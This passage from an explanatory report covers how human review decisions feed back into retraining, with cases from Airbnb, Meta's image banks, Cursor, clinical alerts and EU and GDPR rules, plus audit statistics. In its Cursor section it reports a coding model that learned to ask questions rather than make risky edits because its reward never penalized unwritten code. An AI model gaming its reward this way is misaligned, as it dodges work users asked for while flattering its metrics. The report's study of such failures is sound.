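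The test favours the live labels somewhat. Its cases are the most recent 10% of the live cases, so the same staff produced the training and test labels with the same software. They also saw the existing system's suggestions, and the conversation experiment showed that these can shift people's answers towards a model's. The helpfulness score comes from two automatic judges, each of which agrees with experts about 80% of the time. In a separate comparison, people preferred the retrained model's reply in 60% of cases and the old one's in 33%. Staff also used the suggested replies 4.5% more often. Zhao and colleagues leave customer satisfaction and the time taken to solve a problem for later work.

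Part of the advantage may come from the company's filter. Before training, a language model and a set of rules remove labels that look inconsistent, such as a document marked irrelevant even though the employee's reply relied on it. The filter discards 14.3% of the examples for the search and ranking models and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies. Without the filter, the retrained search model found 67.0% of relevant documents, the same as with offline labels.

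Recording which replies staff send adds information that their stated preferences lack, because an employee may like the sound of a reply and still not be willing to send it. When the company trained on clear preferences alone, the helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the overlap with the right documents fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When it kept only the preferred replies that staff had sent to customers, helpfulness was 0.718 and the overlap rose to 0.137.

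Producing these labels takes staff extra time. The median times for the four steps add up to nearly 6 minutes per case, or about an hour a day at 11 cases. The average times add up to nearly 16 minutes, although a few very long gaps inflate them. Zhao and colleagues report that staff who labelled cases stayed about as productive as those who did not, but warn that people may tire of labelling over a period longer than their short trial.

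One proposal for reducing the work is to make most labels optional and ask mainly about cases where the model is uncertain. That would bring the system much closer to a fallback loop. It would also skew the selection of labelled cases, so the proposal includes weights to correct for this.

Other companies report gains that are harder to compare. NVIDIA uses employees' feedback to improve an internal assistant that serves over 30,000 people. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) report in *Adaptive Data Flywheel* that a retrained model a tenth the size of the previous one now directs questions to the right part of the system with 96% accuracy and 70% less delay. This mainly saves money and time. They mention limited user feedback as one of the difficulties.

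### A cartoon in a matching bank

A human decision can also cause repeated errors without retraining. Meta keeps "banks" of images that its reviewers have judged to violate its rules. Software converts each image into a string of data called a hash and looks for the same image elsewhere on Meta's platforms. For some banks, the software can remove every match automatically.

In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that resembled the crest of the national police and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it sixteen months later because it matched an image in a bank for criminal organisations. A reviewer had added the cartoon to the bank by mistake, according to *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions. When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal under a different rule,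 and it restored the post only after the Board took up the case.

Meta had removed the same cartoon from other users' posts. Of the 215 users who appealed, 210 succeeded, yet the image stayed in the bank. Each successful appeal was a human decision that contradicted the first one, but Meta applied it only to the post in question. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time of the removal, but a month later nobody had acted on it.

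Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image enters this type of bank. So either two people made the same mistake or the safeguard failed. People who review an image later can also receive guidance from the bank, which might lead them to repeat the first reviewer's mistake.

The bank removed only copies of one cartoon, whereas a retrained model might have started to remove other drawings of the police as well. The error was also easy to undo once someone looked, because deleting one entry stopped the removals. A company can't remove the effect of a single false label from a trained model as easily.

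Meta's reply in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* (last updated in 2023) describes an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses the removal of an image after a small number of successful appeals, if they make up a reasonable share of all appeals, and sends the image back for review. Some teams already used it, and Meta expected more to follow. For some established image banks, staff find images with many appeals within 48 hours.

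The Board asked Meta to publish error rates for its banks by type of rule. Meta declined, on the grounds that the rates would give an incomplete picture. It also barred the Board from disclosing how many posts the company had removed because of the mistake. The Board called the number significant even for a company of Meta's size, but outsiders can't calculate how many removals one decision caused.

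### A coding model that made fewer edits

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on signals from people using it. Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) reports that the model at one point learned an unwanted behavior, asking the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write.

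A question can be the right response to an ambiguous request, and Cursor wanted the model to ask in such cases. But nothing in the reward would eventually make asking worse than editing. Under Chow's rule, a model that faces no penalty for asking should edit only when it is certain. This simplifies Cursor's actual reward, which has more parts.

Cursor noticed the problem by monitoring how often the model made edits, and changed the reward to stabilise that rate. Cursor says the rate would otherwise have dropped steeply. A company that tracked only rejected edits could have mistaken the drop for progress, because a model that edits less also makes fewer bad edits. In the accounts department, an operator sets the threshold and can look it up, whereas here training shifted the point at which the model deferred to the user, and the shift was visible only in the model's behaviour.

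The post also mentions broken tool calls, which are failed attempts by the model to run another program. Cursor fixed the problem by counting these calls as negative examples. In both cases, the model had learned to produce a kind of output that the penalties didn't cover.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes another Cursor product, a model that predicts a programmer's next action and shows its suggestion only when it is confident enough. The company trains the model on which suggestions users accept and reject, so the suggestions it withholds get no direct feedback. If the model's confidence in a useful kind of suggestion is too low, users have no chance to accept it, and the confidence can stay too low. The reverse happens in a fallback loop, where people judge the doubtful cases and confidence that is too high can go uncorrected.

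### Clinicians who reject good advice

Hospitals and clinics hold large numbers of overrides. Studies of software that warns about medication have found that clinicians override between 46% and 96% of the warnings. It is tempting to treat each override as a correction and train on it, but Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, argue that overrides have several causes and that only some of them point to bad advice:

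| Reason for the override | Example | What the developer should change |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician has information that the system lacks | The patient admits to not taking the prescribed medicine | The system's inputs |
| The clinician disagrees on the same information | The patient's potassium level is too high | The recommendation |
| Time, staff or tools are short | There is no time to advise the patient during this visit | Nothing (leave the case out) |
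| A local rule applies | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The system's information about local rules |
| The clinician lacks skill or confidence | A nurse has never started a patient on this drug | The estimate of the clinician's skill, and perhaps the support on offer |

The main example is a patient with heart failure for whom guidelines recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that lowers the risk of a hospital stay. An experienced doctor checks the patient's test results and accepts the recommendation. A recently trained nurse practitioner agrees with the guidelines but has never started the treatment alone, so refers the patient to a cardiologist. Another inexperienced clinician, who accepts 95% of recommendations, accepts this one out of habit. Only the first decision provides much information about whether the drug suits the patient. The third looks like agreement but may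 be automation bias.

Singh and colleagues then describe a hypothetical case in which 35 of 50 primary-care doctors reject the drug because they are unsure how to manage it. A system that treats every rejection as evidence against the drug would stop recommending it, although the recommendation was right and the doctors needed help. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias.

The proposed remedy is to estimate each clinician's skill along with the value of the recommendation. In the framework, the chance that a clinician accepts is

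1 / (1 + e^(−β × D)),

where D is the advantage of the recommended treatment over the usual alternative, and β increases with the clinician's skill. When β is close to zero, the decision is nearly a coin toss, so it reveals little about D.

Some made-up values for β show how this would work. If all 50 doctors have a β of 1, the best-fitting value of D is −0.85, so the drug looks worse than the alternative. If β is 0.2 for the 35 who reject the drug and still 1 for the other 15, the best-fitting value is about +1.06, and the system continues to recommend the drug. D becomes positive when the β of those 35 doctors drops below 15/35, or about 0.43.

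The answer therefore depends heavily on the skill estimates, which the system has to infer from patterns in the decisions because nobody records which overrides come from a lack of skill. If it mistook 35 careful doctors for unskilled ones, it would keep recommending a drug that they had good reason to avoid. In Allegheny County, call screeners who departed from faulty risk scores were often right, so discounting people who disagree with a system can also discard real corrections.

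Tracking patient outcomes could help. Singh and colleagues propose following blood pressure, hospital stays and other results for weeks or months after each decision. They think this works best in clinics that are paid for results, because a doctor paid per visit may have a financial reason to refer the patient. Even then, the results after a rejected recommendation only show how the patient did on the alternative. If the system stops recommending the drug altogether, clinicians can no longer accept that recommendation, so the system stops receiving the data that might lead it to recommend the drug again.

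The framework comes from work on a deployed system, but it was still untested as a theory in April 2026. Singh and colleagues say they are validating specific predictions and will report the results separately.

The same problem could arise in the accounts department. Suppose the software correctly suggests "lease" for a rented machine, but the clerks don't know how to book a lease and choose "equipment" instead. The file would record their change as a correction, and retraining on it would teach the software to suggest "equipment".

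### Confident errors and comparison groups

Of these records, only the one from Gorongosa gives figures for a random sample of answers that the system accepted by itself, and those figures come from a single check. Elsewhere, the people harmed by confident errors, such as cardholders and Facebook users, reported them. People report the errors that they notice and that harm them. Customers have less reason to complain about a refund that is too large than about one that is too small, so retraining on complaints could make a system steadily more generous without making it more accurate.

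It is also hard to tell how much the human decisions improved these systems. Miao and colleagues compared using a fifth of the human labels with using all of them, but not with using an equal number chosen at random, so their results don't show that low-confidence photographs were the best ones to label. At Airbnb, the live and offline labels differed in source, software and filtering. The fraud replays provide the fairest comparison because they tested every model on the same payments with the same number of checks, but the models never ran side by side on new payments.

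Before-and-after figures are weak evidence that retraining helped. Suppose the accounts department retrains its software in June and finds 20% fewer complaints from suppliers in July. The new labels may have helped, or July may have had fewer difficult invoices. If the department had left a random tenth of the invoices with the old model, it could check whether complaints fell there too. Complaints would still cover only the mistakes that suppliers noticed, so somebody would also have to review a random sample of invoices from both groups.

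## Legal duties and audits

Suppose a bank's software defers a loan application to an officer, who rejects it. The rejection settles that applicant's case, but if the bank stores it as a fallback label, the next version of the software becomes a little more likely to reject similar applicants, whose applications an officer may never review. The officer usually doesn't know whether the bank will train on the decision. If the applicant appeals and gets the loan, the rejection may still stay in the training file, just as the cartoon stayed in Meta's image bank after 210 successful appeals.

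Managers often have only the deferral rate to go by. If it falls from 20% to 15%, the software may have improved, a wrong estimate may have caused lock-in, or somebody may have lowered the threshold. European and American rules cover parts of this problem but largely leave companies to work out the cause.

### When the EU's rules apply

The EU's AI Act (2024) puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

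| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by then | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems already on the market and meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Machinery, including industrial robots, now falls under its own regulation. The European Commission must add matching requirements to that regulation that apply by 2 August 2028.

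Annex III covers credit scoring but exempts fraud detection, and it doesn't list bookkeeping or social media moderation. So none of these duties apply to the accounts department, card-fraud models or systems like Meta's image banks.

Under the exception for older systems, a bank that starts using a credit-scoring system in November 2027 doesn't have to meet the high-risk duties unless the design later changes significantly. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether monthly retraining on fallback labels counts as such a change, so the bank could argue that the design is the same even if a year of retraining has changed many of the system's decisions.

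### The rule on feedback loops

The most relevant rule is paragraph 4 of *Article 15* in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act. It covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must design them to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. They must also address any such feedback loops with "appropriate mitigation measures", which the article doesn't specify.

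Copied suggestions fit this wording well, because the model's output becomes a label that shapes the next model. Lock-in fits less well, because the damage comes from missing labels. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, applies the rule to a hiring tool that learns outcomes only for the candidates it advanced. That reading would also cover a system that learns only from the cases it deferred, but it is one commentator's, and courts can't have tested it because the duty doesn't apply yet.

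It is also unclear which systems "continue to learn". Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this as automatically adapting how functions are carried out. Software that updates itself after every fallback decision clearly qualifies. If an employee retrains the model once a month and releases a new version, the provider could argue that no version learns after its release. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find other legal shortcomings in Article 15.

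The rules on training data in the European Commission's *Article 10* don't depend on this distinction. Data for training and testing must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must manage labeling, look for gaps in the data, and check for harmful biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A dataset of only fallback labels has no cases from above the threshold, so it seems unlikely to represent the whole stream. A random audit could fill this gap, but Article 10 doesn't mention audits, deferral, or labels from people who saw the model's answer.

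### Human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says an organization chart doesn't prove that overseers meet these requirements. It recommends naming the reviewer and recording what triggers an intervention and who handles cases the reviewer can't settle.

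Awareness may not help much, because workers in the conversation experiment who knew that the suggestions came from AI followed them about as much as workers who didn't. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Deployers control part of that context, such as how many cases a reviewer has to finish in an hour.

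These duties concern the case under review. Neither article requires anyone to tell reviewers that their decisions will become training labels. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk Annex III system makes or supports decisions about them, but Article 26 doesn't require deployers to mention training.

The Act requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, though both already know the system's answer. Exceptions are possible for policing, migration and border control.

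A provider could still make audits compulsory for deployers. Article 14 lets it pass some oversight measures on to them, and Article 26 obliges them to follow the instructions for use. If the instructions call for a random audit of 2% of automated decisions, the deployer has to carry it out.

### Changes planned in advance

Retraining is a problem for any approval system because it changes the product after assessment. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". *Article 3*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines this as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects whether the system still meets the requirements. A changed purpose also counts. A deployer that makes such a modification takes on the provider's duties, so a bank that retrains a purchased credit model on its officers' decisions may become the provider.

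Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a change to a system that continues to learn isn't substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A provider can't know in advance what reviewers will decide, but it can set the procedure, such as which labels to use, how far the threshold may move and which tests a new version must pass. Article 43 doesn't specify how detailed the description has to be, or whether a procedure counts as a predetermined change when the resulting decisions are unpredictable.

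For most uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body would have to approve the retraining plan.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such plans when manufacturers apply to market medical devices. Manufacturers can then make the covered changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains which modifications still require a new application. FDA guidance isn't legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens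 points out.

None of the three parts specifically addresses labels from the device's own users. Suppose a manufacturer plans to retrain X-ray software every three months on radiologists' decisions about deferred scans, and promises that each version will detect at least 90% of tumours in a test. If the same radiologists label the test scans, and they have missed some tumours because they followed the software, those tumours won't be counted in the test, and the software can pass with a real detection rate below 90%. An FDA reviewer could ask for independent test labels, but would first have to notice the problem in the plan.

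### When human involvement is real

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the Omnibus leaves it unchanged. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

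Article 22 of the GDPR clearly covers a loan refusal that the software issues by itself. An application that the software defers to a loan officer falls outside the article only if the officer really makes the decision. Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement.

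The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with a related question in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose loan application a bank then refused. When she asked how it had arrived at the score, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, so the score can fall under Article 22 even if a person at the bank signs the refusal.

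The judgment concerned two separate organisations, so it doesn't directly settle what happens when a bank's own officers accept suggestions from the bank's own software. It also doesn't specify how often a person must disagree, but the confidence threshold allows a rough check. If the scores are calibrated and the threshold is 0.80, every deferred case has more than a 20% chance of a wrong suggestion. If officers change only 2% of suggestions, either they are accepting most of the wrong ones or the model's confidence scores are far too low. Hiding the suggestions from officers in a random sample of deferred cases would show which explanation is right.

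### Using a decision about a person for training

A bank that collects information from an applicant to decide on a loan may later use it, together with the officer's decision, to train software. The GDPR allows organisations to reuse personal data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one, or if the person consents or a specific legal provision allows it. To judge compatibility, organisations have to consider the link between the purposes, the context in which they collected the data, the data's sensitivity, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption. They must also inform the person before using the data for the new purpose.

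Article 22 of the GDPR has no separate rule for fallback labels. A bank could argue that training a model to make better loan decisions is closely related to the purpose for which it collected the data. The argument is weaker if a software supplier combines decisions from many banks to build a product for sale. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep track of the original purpose for which personal data was collected, but it doesn't settle whether training is compatible with that purpose.

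People can also ask an organisation to correct inaccurate data. If a bank officer confused two applicants, correcting the customer record won't change a copy in the training file, and deleting that copy won't change a model that has already learned from it. The bank needs to know which model versions were trained on the incorrect label.

### Three explanations for fewer deferrals

Suppose the accounts department handles 10,000 invoices a month, and after retraining the number of deferrals drops from 2,000 to 1,500. If the department has kept the old version of the software, it can find the reason in three steps:

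1. Run the old version, with its old threshold, on the new month's invoices. If it also defers about 1,500, the invoices have changed and the new version isn't the cause.
2. If the old version defers about 2,000, apply the old threshold to the new version's scores. If the number of deferrals goes back up to about 2,000, somebody's change to the threshold explains the drop.
3. If it stays near 1,500, retraining has raised the scores. Have people review a random sample of the invoices that the old version would have deferred but the new version decided by itself.

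The table shows what the reviews might find in each case if 500 invoices moved from the queue to the software and the software still made 400 errors on the other 8,000. In the lock-in row, the 500 are all of one type, which the software gets wrong 40% of the time.

| Explanation | Errors among the 500 | Error rate of all automated decisions | Errors expected in 100 reviews of the 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
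| Improvement | 25 | 5.0% | 5 |
| Lower threshold | 110 | 6.0% | 22 |
| Lock-in | 200 | 7.1% | 40 |

Sampling from all automated invoices would be a poor way to find this lock-in. The department would need about 2,100 reviews in each of the two months to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5.0% to 7.1%. A hundred reviews of the right 500 invoices are enough, because the difference between 5 errors and 40 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

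Lowering the threshold isn't necessarily a mistake. If an error costs five times as much as a deferral, automating an invoice with a 22% chance of error costs, on average, only 1.1 times as much as deferring it.

### How many automated cases to review

Comparing versions can't reveal a confident error that both make, so the department also needs to audit a random sample of all the software's decisions. If reviewers find 8 errors in 160 audited invoices, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6% to 9.6%. For 8,000 automated invoices, that is about 200 to 760 errors. Auditing four times as many invoices would roughly halve the width of the interval. For example, 32 errors in 640 invoices would give an interval of 3.6% to 7.0%. The department could combine four months of audits to reach 640, but the estimate would then describe a mixture of four versions.

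An audit that finds no errors doesn't prove that there are none. If the true error rate is r, the chance of finding none in n reviews is (1 − r)^n. For 300 reviews, this chance is 5% when r is about 1%, so the department can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to about 80 errors among the 8,000 invoices. This upper bound is approximately 3/n.

A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate for one type of invoice. If a type makes up 1% of automated invoices and the software gets 40% of them wrong, there is a 30% chance that 300 reviews will include none of these errors. The department should therefore sample important types separately and record each invoice's chance of selection, so that it can weight the results.

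An auditor may need sensitive personal data to check, for example, whether errors fall mainly on one ethnic group. The Omnibus added Article 4a to the AI Act to permit the use of such data, under strict conditions, for detecting and correcting bias. Companies may use it only if other data would not work, must restrict access to it, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article allows deployers to use this data but does not require them to.

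### Blind double review

People who see a suggestion tend to follow it, so auditors should decide each case without seeing the software's answer. Otherwise they may miss its errors. The department can mix audited invoices into the normal queue and also hide the suggestion on some of the deferred invoices, so that clerks can't tell which ones are being audited.

If two people review each audited invoice independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 24 errors, the other finds 20, and 16 of the errors are found by both. The second reviewer found 16 of the first reviewer's 24 errors, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer also found two-thirds of all the errors, there are about 30 in total. The two reviewers found 28 different errors between them, so they probably missed about 2.

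This assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. If some invoices mislead both reviewers, the estimate will be too low. When they disagree, a third person with better information should settle the case.

### A fixed test set

The department also needs to keep a random sample of all invoices out of retraining and have it labeled by people who didn't see the software's suggestions. Without this sample, the department can't easily tell whether a change in the audit results comes from the software or from the invoices.

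Testing two versions on the same cases allows a more precise comparison. Suppose the old version gets 100 of 1,000 invoices wrong and the new one gets 90 wrong. The useful evidence comes from the invoices that only one version gets right. If the new version corrected 30 mistakes but made 20 new ones, the improvement could easily be luck, because two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time. If it corrected 11 and made 1 new mistake, the net gain would still be 10, but equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.6% of the time.

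A fixed test set also goes out of date. It won't contain an invoice type that first appears next year, so the new version could fail on that type and still score well. If the department tests many versions and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will tend to choose versions that happen to suit those 1,000 invoices. The department can add a new test set from recent audits each year and keep the old one for comparison.

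### Records and rollback

When an audit finds a problem, the department has to trace it back to particular labels. This requires more than the invoice and the clerk's final answer:

| Stored with each label | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Model version, score and threshold | Explain why the software deferred the case |
| The suggestion, and whether the reviewer saw it | Measure copying |
| Reason for review and chance of selection | Separate audits from deferrals and weight them |
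| Reviewer, time and documents consulted | Find other labels with the same problem |
| Later corrections, and the versions trained on the label | Undo its effects |

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. That may be too short for a fallback loop, because if each retraining uses all earlier labels, a mistake from January still influences the model in December. The Act also doesn't explicitly require a log to show which suggestion a reviewer saw before making a label. These records contain personal data about customers and employees, so a company can't keep everything forever, but it could delete names early and keep the link between each label and the model versions.

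Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model. Suppose the department discovers in July that a clerk has been booking leases as purchases since March. It can reinstall the February version immediately, along with its threshold. But if the false labels stay in the file, the next retraining will bring the error back, so the department has to remove or correct them and retrain. It should also recheck the leases that the software booked between March and July, because reinstalling an old model doesn't change past decisions.

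An old version isn't always safe to use, because cost categories or fraud methods may have changed since February. The department may then have to defer all leases until it has a corrected model.

### What audits cost and what they miss

If a review takes five minutes, the 2,000 deferred invoices take about 167 hours a month. Auditing 160 automated invoices adds about 13 hours, or 27 if two reviewers check each one. The same people usually do both, so an audit can delay deferred cases.

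An audit's direct return depends on how many errors it finds. If an error costs five times as much as a deferral, then by Chow's rule a review is worth its cost when the chance of error is above 20%, provided the reviewer finds the error in time to fix it. In the lock-in example, reviewing 100 of the 500 newly automated invoices would prevent errors that cost as much as 200 deferrals, twice the cost of the reviews. An audit of 160 ordinary automated invoices finds 8 errors, which cost as much as 40 deferrals, so the audit has a net cost of 120 deferrals. The department has to justify that cost by what it learns. The lock-in in the table causes 175 more errors a month than a real improvement would, which cost as much as 875 deferrals, so finding one such problem a month earlier would cover the net cost of about seven months of audits.

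This calculation partly supports Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' objection that random checks on card payments would find too little fraud. But an audit's main purpose is to measure how common errors are.

A more serious objection is that random audits miss rare, severe errors. If 1 in 10,000 automated decisions is disastrous, an audit of 160 cases has a 1.6% chance of including one. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 30,000 reviews, or more than 15 years at 160 a month, so no affordable random audit can show that such errors are absent.

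Prioritizing reviews by possible harm helps with some cases. Suppose 80 of the 8,000 automated invoices are for more than €50,000. The department could review all 80 and a random sample of 80 others without changing its total workload. It would see every large invoice, but its estimate of the error rate among the others would be less precise. Finding 4 errors in the random sample would give an interval of about 2% to 12%.

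This works only if the department can recognise a dangerous case before anyone has reviewed it. A small invoice from a fraudulent supplier may be the first of many, and its amount and the software's score will both look normal. The department could limit the damage by capping what the software may pay a new supplier without a clerk's approval, whatever the confidence score.
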